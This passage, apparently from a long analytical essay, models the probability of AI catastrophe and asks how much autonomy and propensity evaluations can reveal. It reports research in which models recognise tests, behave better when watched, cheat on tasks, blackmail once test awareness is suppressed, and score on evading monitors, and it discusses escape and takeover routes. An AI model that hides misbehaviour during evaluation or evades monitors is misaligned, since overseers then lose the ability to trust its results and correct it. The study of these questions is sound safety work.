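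On Carlsmith's figures, the merged takeover premise has a probability of 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.25. The total is still 5.1%. Alignment difficulty's share of maximum information is still 24%, but the merged premise's share is 38%. Merging the premises moves alignment difficulty from joint first to second without changing any of Carlsmith's estimates.

A ranking of premises therefore depends partly on how the writer divided the argument. A premise that combines several doubts looks more informative than any of its parts, and it is usually harder to investigate. It makes more sense to compare questions that a research project could answer than to compare premises as one writer listed them.

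### A route that avoids the premises

Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop found that one of Carlsmith's steps, the trillion dollars of damage, fitted some takeover scenarios poorly. An AI system might take control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without any large disaster along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make room for this possibility in their probability accounting. They divide the risk of an existential outcome into two parts:

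P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a specified civilisation-scale disaster, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if that disaster happens. The last term includes a gradual loss of human control, in which people delegate more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. Leaving it out means assuming its probability is zero.

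To see what such a route does to the ranking, add one to Carlsmith's chain with a probability of 5%, independent of all six premises. The total is now

1 − (1 − 0.051) × (1 − 0.05) = 9.9%

Learning that alignment is difficult raises the estimated probability of catastrophe to 17.2%, and learning that alignment isn't difficult lowers it to 5.0% instead of zero. Alignment difficulty's share of maximum information falls from about 24% to 6%.

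Carlsmith's other premises lose importance in similar proportion, so their order stays the same. But the new route may have its own premises. If it needs two, with independent probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20, their shares are about 10% and 12%. Both rank above alignment difficulty, even though the new route is about as probable as Carlsmith's chain. This is because each is less likely to be true than any premise in that chain, so confirming it would be a bigger surprise.

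Giving some weight to evidence outside the chain has a similar effect. The workshop participants recommended giving the chain the same weight as the broader arguments in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, such as the one from humans displacing other species. With equal weights, a result about a single premise moves the combined estimate half as far as it moves the chain's estimate, unless it also changes the forecaster's view of the broader arguments.

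### Premises with a common cause

The earlier calculations also assumed that learning about one premise does not change the probability of the others. That is doubtful for alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking, because both depend on how useful power is to AI systems with a wide range of goals.

Suppose the probability that power is useful in this way is 0.5. If it is, alignment difficulty has a probability of 0.7 and harmful power-seeking 0.9. If it isn't, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. The averages across the two cases are still Carlsmith's figures of 0.40 and 0.65, which this illustration treats as unconditional. Within each case, the two premises are independent.

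The probability that both are true is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.335

compared with 0.26 if they were independent. Multiplying by the other four premises gives a total of 6.6% instead of 5.1%. Confirming that alignment is difficult raises the total to 16.5%, not 12.8%, because it also makes the common cause more likely and so raises the probability of harmful power-seeking from 0.65 to 0.84.

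Yet the ranking stays the same. Confirming a premise that every catastrophe needs still divides the total by that premise's probability (6.6% / 0.40 for alignment difficulty), regardless of how the premise is linked to others. Scaling to disempowerment also has a probability of 0.40, so it still ties with alignment difficulty. The common cause is a new candidate for research, and learning whether it holds would move the total to 12.4% or 0.8%. Its share of maximum information is about 13%, slightly more than the 12% for harmful power-seeking.

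The ranking can change when a link alters a premise's probability. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives an example based on a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four safeguards: a technical barrier to extremely powerful AI, a ban on developing it, alignment, and oversight that detects and disables dangerous systems. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. Someone with no idea how likely any of them is to fail might give each a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed. The probability of catastrophe is then 6.25%, and all four safeguards are equally worth investigating.

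Grossi objects that some oversight methods would use AI to supervise AI, which would be useless if alignment has already failed. Allowing for this raises the chance that oversight fails to 75% and the total to 9.4%. Oversight is then the least informative of the four, because confirming that it fails would raise the total to 12.5%, compared with 18.8% for any of the others. Also discounting oversight that amounts to a ban on research raises the total to 10.4%.

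Grossi also considers safeguards that nobody has thought of yet. One such safeguard, with an even chance of failing, would halve the original 6.25%, and four would reduce it to 0.4%. Unlisted safeguards therefore lower the estimate, whereas unlisted routes to catastrophe raise it. One safeguard can also weaken another. If a ban on AI research cuts off funding but then fails, oversight methods may be out of date when someone builds a powerful system anyway. News that a ban is likely to be attempted would then be partly good and partly bad.

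### When survival needs many conditions

A model is conjunctive about an outcome if several things must all happen to produce it, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. Carlsmith's chain is conjunctive about catastrophe. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that catastrophe is disjunctive and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse. In this view, survival requires a strategy for deploying powerful AI that prevents others from causing a global disaster, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that function well enough internally to manage the deployment safely. A failure in any of these leads to ruin.

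If the two premises with probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9 are instead treated as conditions for survival, uncertainty raises the median risk of catastrophe to 91%, while the mean is 75%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that an analyst who relied on the median could therefore make added uncertainty look reassuring or frightening just by choosing whether the premises are conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

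Soares's argument also changes how much an answer about alignment would affect the estimated risk. Suppose technical alignment has a 0.4 chance of success and the other two conditions have 0.5 each. These figures are invented to give a 90% risk. If we learn that researchers will solve alignment, the risk falls only to 75%, because the other two conditions can still fail. The next table compares the illustrations.

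| Model | Total now | If alignment is difficult | If it isn't | Share of maximum information | Questions with a larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | 5.1% | 12.8% | 0% | 24% | None |
| Last three premises merged | 5.1% | 12.8% | 0% | 24% | Takeover by misaligned systems (38%) |
| Independent 5% route added | 9.9% | 17.2% | 5.0% | 6% | Both premises of the new route (12% and 10%) |
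| Common cause added | 6.6% | 16.5% | 0% | 26% | None |
| Survival needs three conditions | 90% | 100% | 75% | 31% | None |

In the last row, "difficult" means researchers fail to solve alignment. Alignment stays near the top of the ranking in most of these models, but the total probability of catastrophe after good news ranges from 0% to 75%. The value of an alignment result depends more on whether other routes to catastrophe exist than on whether the premises are correlated.

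### Adding time

The economist behind the survey later argued that AI risk analysts spend too much effort refining probabilities and too little questioning the structure of their models. To demonstrate this, the economist replaced the chain with a model in which the outcome depends on which event happens first. Each simulated run assigns dates, drawn largely from the survey answers, to an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of that fall is not reassuring, because it comes from runs in which something else destroys humanity first.

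Respondents' median date for a catastrophe was in the mid-2050s, before their median date of 2060 for solving alignment. About a fifth of them expected alignment to be solved first, and the race model includes those cases. In that model, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

In such a model, the speed of AI progress affects the risk even if progress is certain to continue. If a test result suggests that dangerous systems will arrive ten years earlier than expected, the estimated risk rises because there is less time to solve alignment. Carlsmith's feasibility premise covers only whether such systems are possible by 2070. The race model is still crude in other ways, since it treats alignment as a single event that removes all of the risk. In an exploratory version, the economist also counted it as a success if researchers developed a reliable test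 of whether an AI is aligned before anyone used that AI for high-stakes work. This lowered the estimated risk considerably. An evaluation in that version can prevent a catastrophe as well as change the estimated probability of one. The economist had less confidence in this version than in the main model.

### A working network for cyberattacks

None of these illustrations uses a real test score as an input, but the model that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does. It concerns people who use AI for cyberattacks, not misaligned AI, but it shows how analysts can trace uncertainty to particular parts of a network.

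They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack. The probability of success depends on a chain of steps, such as gaining access to a computer network and moving through it. The model's top-level inputs are scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one made up of hacking puzzles and the other of real software vulnerabilities. Each score represents the hardest task that an AI system can complete, and a change in it can alter several factors at once.

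People had to supply the numbers that connect the benchmarks to the factors. For a ransomware attack on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI capable of a given task. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to simulate experts. They then drew thousands of samples from the estimates to get a distribution of annual damage.

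Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta to find out where the uncertainty comes from. It measures how much the distribution of the total damage changes, in shape or position, when one factor is held fixed. Unlike the shares of variance calculated earlier, it takes account of the whole distribution, which helps when a few extreme outcomes dominate. No single factor explained the uncertainty in any of the nine scenarios, and they conclude that all four factors contribute to a similar degree.

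They also asked a different question, which was how much each factor contributed to the increase in expected damage from AI. Because the factors multiply, each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which it rose. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the higher chance of success would be credited with two-thirds of the increase. The main factor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

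The results depend heavily on who supplies the network's estimates. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

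A similar network for misalignment would be harder to build. Cyberattacks are common, so analysts can start from records of past attacks, though these are incomplete. The cyberattack model also assumes that a human attacker wants to cause harm and has full access to the AI's abilities, so it needs no node for whether the AI itself would try to cause harm. A misalignment network would need that node, and analysts couldn't estimate it from hacking benchmark scores.

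Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, decline to rank the assumptions behind AI catastrophe. They separate autonomous misalignment from harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive pressure to deploy, and they reject any single multiplication of probabilities meant to cover all four. An assumption such as the adequacy of human oversight may be essential to one pathway and barely relevant to another. They think sensitivity analysis could identify which assumptions matter most once individual pathways have models that measurements can constrain. For now, they suggest that anyone comparing two estimates of the total risk should first check which pathways each includes.

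## How much can autonomy evaluations still tell us as capabilities rise?

Autonomy evaluations mainly bear on capability premises, the claims in a risk model that AI systems can do what a catastrophe requires. Showing that one of these premises is false rules out the routes to catastrophe that depend on it. For example, a system that can't break out of its developer's computers can't cause a catastrophe that requires escape, regardless of whether it wants to escape or anyone is watching. This argument from inability lets an evaluator skip questions about the system's aims, which are much harder to test.

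The argument can be made only while the capability premise might be false. Suppose a catastrophe requires one capability premise to be true, and the probabilities of the other premises multiply to 0.10. The figures are invented. The table shows what we would gain by learning for certain whether the capability premise is true.

| Probability of the capability premise | Total now | Total if true | Total if false | Value of information (bits) | Share of maximum information |
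|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0% | 10% | 0% | 0.034 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 5.0% | 10% | 0% | 0.052 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 10% | 0% | 0.007 | 1.6% |

When the capability premise has a probability of 0.10, answering the capability question would provide 42% of the information we could gain about whether a catastrophe will happen. That is still little information, because the estimated probability of catastrophe is only 1%. At 0.50 the share is smaller but the amount is larger, and the amount peaks at about 0.37. At 0.95 both are low, because we expect a yes, which would hardly change the estimate. A no would still be excellent news, but its probability is only 5%.

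The same thing happens to Carlsmith's feasibility premise. At his 2021 figure of 0.65, its share is about 11%. If someone now puts it at 0.95 and keeps his other five figures, the total is 7.5% and the premise's share drops to about 1.5%.

Meanwhile, the other premises become more worth studying. Suppose the 0.10 in the illustration is the product of a 0.25 chance that the systems would try to cause the harm and a 0.40 chance that safeguards would then fail. While the capability premise is at 0.10, learning that the systems would try raises the total probability from 1% to 4%, and the question of whether they would try is worth 0.020 bits. Once the capability premise reaches 0.95, learning this raises the total from 9.5% to 38%, and the question is worth 0.213 bits, more than ten times as much.

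A test can also become less informative while the premise is still uncertain. Suppose the premise has a probability of 0.50 and the test tasks are somewhat easier than the harmful plan. Systems that could carry out the plan pass 95% of the time, and systems that couldn't pass 10% of the time. A pass raises the total probability of catastrophe from 5% to 9%, and a fail lowers it to 0.5%. A few generations later, systems that still couldn't carry out the plan pass 85% of the time, so a pass raises the total only to 5.3%. Evaluators can fix this by writing harder tasks, but that doesn't help if the premise has become very likely.

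### What the time horizon measures now

In METR's latest results, Kinniment and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

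METR needed the new tasks because models could already do nearly all of the old ones. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. But she also noted that the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old tasks could barely distinguish between models at that level. November's estimate of 27 hours is close to her January forecast after all, though it was measured on different tasks.

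Part of the uncertainty in time horizons comes from the human attempts used for comparison. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for failed human attempts and for completion times based on only a few attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

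Equal multiples of the time tasks take humans also don't always represent equal progress for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the usual assumption held up fairly well, which is reassuring for recent measurements.

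A model can succeed at some tasks well beyond its time horizon, and a harmful plan might be one of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An argument from inability also depends on the model having done its best. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That check becomes harder if models recognise tests and adapt their reasoning to them. Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's study of agents inside AI companies, reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

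### When the case for safety rests on inability

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

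The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR (2025) had also relied partly on limited capability when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. It thought the model could be doing some misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limits and partly because of experience with previous models.

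As this support weakens, the total in the illustration rises. With the capability premise at 0.10 and the others at 0.10 combined, the total is 1%. If a stronger model raises the capability premise to 0.95, the total rises to 9.5%, even though the model's motives and the company's safeguards are no worse. To bring the total back to 1%, the combined probability of the other premises has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.011. That requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about one-tenth, meaning results that are about ten times as probable if the developer's models are well-behaved or well-guarded as they are if the models would try to cause harm and get past the safeguards.

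Those results would have to come from the parts of the case that METR found inadequate. Some of those parts also depend on the models' limited capabilities, since several claims about motives in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assume that the models probably can't evade oversight unnoticed. If a model could, its clean record would be weaker evidence about its motives.

As a rough illustration, suppose systems that would not try to cause harm always have a clean record. If systems that would try are bad at hiding it, perhaps 10% of them also have a clean record, and seeing one lowers the probability that a system would try from 0.25 to 0.03. If they are good at hiding it, perhaps 80% have a clean record, and the probability falls only to 0.21. With the capability premise at 0.95 and the safeguards premise at 0.40, the total after the same clean record is 1.2% in the first case and 8.0% in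 the second. Treating the premises as independent would miss this second effect of rising capabilities.

Experiments on current models also suggest that capability is no longer the main difference between safer and riskier systems. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 29 sets of tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, much as a premise chain does, and compared the products with each model's failure rate in 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful objective and an AI monitor missed it.

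Huang and colleagues found that the combined score correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84 across models, and at 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in evading monitors. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason before answering were more capable than versions that don't, and also scored higher on misaligned motives. If that holds more widely, a rise in capability is also evidence about motives.

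Since no model has escaped control permanently, the study can compare its scores only with simulated failures. The simulations also combine the same traits that the scores measure, so we should expect some correlation. The study is decent evidence that a capability score alone is a poor guide to which current model is riskier, but weak evidence about the probability of a real catastrophe.

### Capabilities that remain uncertain

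Asking whether AI systems can do long software tasks is no longer very informative, but a catastrophe would require other abilities that are still in doubt.

Tests of whether agents can get past oversight leave much more room for surprise than a coding test that every new model passes. *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* gives figures from METR's study of agents inside AI companies, in which METR judged that the agents could not make rogue deployments highly robust. Agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts, while monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. But the study did not cover indirect ways of undermining human control, so a model could do badly on such tests and still have influence that nobody measured.

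Whether AIs can operate for long outside test settings is also uncertain. This matters because a system that escaped from its developer's computers would have to keep itself running without help. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically. A rogue system would face messier conditions than most software projects involve, including locked accounts, failing machines and people trying to stop it.

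Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between benchmark results and ordinary work is very large. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements, using a general index of capabilities, with horizons from work inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence against reading the benchmark as a forecast of ordinary work, but companies' internal tasks don't test for sabotage either. Real incidents offer some evidence of a different kind. For example, METR has investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

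Research judgement is a third open question, because AI systems that could direct AI research might quickly become much more capable. For its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work is needed.

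Weak judgement has not prevented AI from speeding up research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. By August Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and ai.rud.is noted that the company rated this risk "low" with less confidence than before. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

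That judgement relied on much more than benchmarks. Anthropic gave METR metrics on its training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The result is therefore less informative for outside forecasters, who have to decide how far to trust METR's interpretation, than for someone who saw the data.

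### How much time is left to study the other premises

Someone who is already sure that dangerous capabilities are coming can still learn from autonomy evaluations when to expect them. Carlsmith's chain does not include that date, but it affects the risk in a model where the outcome depends on whether alignment research keeps up with AI progress.

Autonomy results have recently changed experts' views about the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz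 had already expected fast progress and changed his view only slightly.

The range matters a great deal for planning. A dangerous capability that was four years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years away at twice the pace, and 16 months away at 3 times. If the acceleration continues to grow, the capability would arrive even sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes no bottleneck appears, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

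By a rough calculation, the time horizon would take 22 months (6.2 doublings) at the current rate to grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time human work. Changing the doubling time by 10% moves that date by about two months, and changing today's horizon by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves it by about four. The gap between benchmark and real-world horizons could have a larger effect. If real-world horizons are 33 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI, they reach 2,000 hours about 18 months later, assuming they double at the same rate. Naam finds that they have been growing more slowly, so the delay could be longer.

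Choosing a different threshold matters about as much. If the harmful plan took only a month of work (160 hours), the benchmark horizon would reach that length in nine months instead of 22. No evaluation has established how long a task an AI would have to complete to escape control, and length may not be the right measure. Finding out how benchmark performance relates to the specific abilities a takeover would need would therefore improve the forecast more than measuring the doubling time more precisely.

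The dates determine which research can finish in time. A three-year study of whether safeguards work on capable models would end too late if the 22-month estimate is right, but in time if Naam's 18 months are added to it. Evaluators would also need that time to develop better tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

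## How much can propensity evaluations tell us if models recognise tests?

As premises about AI capabilities approach certainty, the estimate depends more on what AI systems would choose to do. Propensity evaluations address this directly, but a misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. The value of a result therefore depends on how often such a model would pass.

Suppose one premise in Carlsmith's 5.1% chain, with a probability of 0.40, were only that the model under test is misaligned. This skips the step from one model to all later ones, which would make any result even weaker evidence. Using rates invented for illustration, Tests A and B each flag 10% of aligned models, but Test A flags 80% of misaligned models and Test B flags only 20%.

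| Test and result | Chance of this result | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the premise | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, flag | 38% | 8 | 0.84 | 10.8% |
| Test A, clean | 62% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| Test B, flag | 14% | 2 | 0.57 | 7.3% |
| Test B, clean | 86% | 0.89 | 0.37 | 4.8% |

Learning for certain whether the premise is true would provide 24% of the maximum information. Test A misjudges only one model in seven, but it provides only about 10%. Test B provides about 0.4%.

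Recognition alone could make Test A perform no better than Test B. If three-quarters of misaligned models recognise Test A and always behave well when they do, the test can catch only models in the remaining quarter. If it catches 80% of those, it catches 20% of all misaligned models.

Reducing Test B's false positives would strengthen its flags much more than its clean results. If misaligned models pass 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a clean result can't fall below 0.8, even if aligned models always pass, so it can't lower the total below 4.5%. The likelihood ratio of a flag has no upper limit, and would rise from 2 to 20 if Test B flagged only 1% of aligned models instead of 10%. A flag would then raise the total to 11.9%, close to the 12.8% that certainty of misalignment would give. But flags would be rare, so the test would still provide only 1.7% of the maximum information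 on average.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The study's measure of recognition was AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

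The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. On a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, the best of nine models had scored 0.83.

Small differences in score between models mean little, because the method also affects the scores. Questions that work well for one model can understate another's score by up to 0.08. Scores also depend on which AI wrote the real-use transcripts, since every judge rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of other models.

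This procedure asks the model directly, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Developers usually measure unprompted recognition by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports very few such mentions in its tests, but says it is likely that models are sometimes aware of being tested without revealing it.

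A new model can identify more evaluations than its predecessor when asked, yet mention them less often unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who saw only the unprompted mentions might have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

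Researchers have therefore looked for recognition inside models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, can be inspected. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an evaluator, to find a direction in the activations that represents the difference. In every model, at the best layer, this direction separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts whose activations looked most test-like were hardly more likely to produce one. The test questions and conversations also differed in topic and style, so some of the separation may not reflect a belief about being tested.

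In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its output. In real coding sessions, the descriptions referred to a test in two of 50 transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

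The descriptions sometimes invent details, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one of 50 sampled points referred to a test. They advise using the percentages to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. These studies make it fairly clear that recent models can often recognise tests and that their written reasoning is a poor guide to when they do.

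### What recognition does to behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. *Value Leakage* (2026), which tests whether a model's own values silently bias its answers, checked this by adding a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Measured bias fell greatly for almost all the models.

Suppressing a model's recognition of tests can increase misbehaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes an Anthropic experiment that gave a Claude model an opportunity to blackmail someone. When researchers suppressed 28 internal representations linked to evaluation awareness, mentions of a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from none of the runs to 13 out of 180, or about 7%. Suppressing representations may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so 7% isn't necessarily the rate in real use.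 But an evaluator who saw only the original result would have underestimated the risk. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its sense that content was fake or suspicious.

Models may not need to recognise a particular test to behave differently in it. In a study from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, researchers trained models on documents describing how people typically design safety evaluations. The documents contained no test questions or examples of good behaviour. One model's rate of harmful actions in a set of workplace dilemmas fell from 56.3% to 3.2%, and the improvement remained in answers that never mentioned a test. The training may have made the model more cautious in general, since it also refused 12.3% of harmless requests, up from 4.5%. The researchers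 did not compare these results with behaviour in realistic use, which could have shown whether the model had become more cautious or was behaving better only in tests.

The effect also varies from model to model. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted the activations of several open models to increase or decrease test awareness. With less awareness, Qwen3 carried out 42% of harmful tasks instead of 20%. However, more awareness raised QwQ's compliance from 36% to 56%. Some models apparently comply because they assume that tests have no real consequences. Google DeepMind saw the same reasoning in Gemini, which sometimes misbehaved more when it suspected it was being evaluated.

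What a model thinks a test is for also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described them as tests of its abilities than when it described them as tests of its limits.

Recognition can make a flag less likely when the premise is true, because misaligned models behave well in tests, and more likely when it is false, because harmless models treat a test as fiction. If recognition cut Test A's detection rate to 20% and raised its false-alarm rate to 20%, flags and clean results would both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither would change our estimate of the premise's probability.

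By contrast, a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found that adding or removing remarks about a test in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. This leaves open whether recognising a test without mentioning it affects the answers. Huang and colleagues found that the models they tested averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation but only 0.18 for deliberately underperforming and 0.21 for sabotaging controls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the more aware models but seldom acted against monitoring.

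An evaluator who can't tell whether recognition has spoiled a test should average over the possibilities. If the test is equally likely to match Test A or Test B, the average detection rate is 50%. A flag then raises the total to 9.9%, and a clean result lowers it to 3.5%.

### Whether results carry over to new situations

A model can also pass a test without faking good behaviour and still fail elsewhere, because it has learned how to behave in only one kind of situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, studied this with three tests in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took these harmful actions in 22% of runs on average.

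Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But training on close copies of the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. They therefore consider training on close copies risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

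Suppose training on examples similar to Test A teaches misaligned models to pass it 90% of the time, without making them any less misaligned elsewhere. Aligned models also pass 90% of the time, so a pass now has a likelihood ratio of 1, and outsiders learn nothing from the score even though it is much better than before.

Training worked better on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, whereas in the tests Claude itself faces the dilemma and can act. A dataset of these advice examples about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like examples produced the same improvement on the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its alignment. Among the released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like examples and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than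 Claude Opus 4.5.

A score is therefore more informative if we know how the developer achieved it. If a model rarely blackmails anyone after training on ethical advice, that is some evidence of how it would behave in other dilemmas. The same low rate is mostly evidence about blackmail scenarios if the developer trained the model on them.

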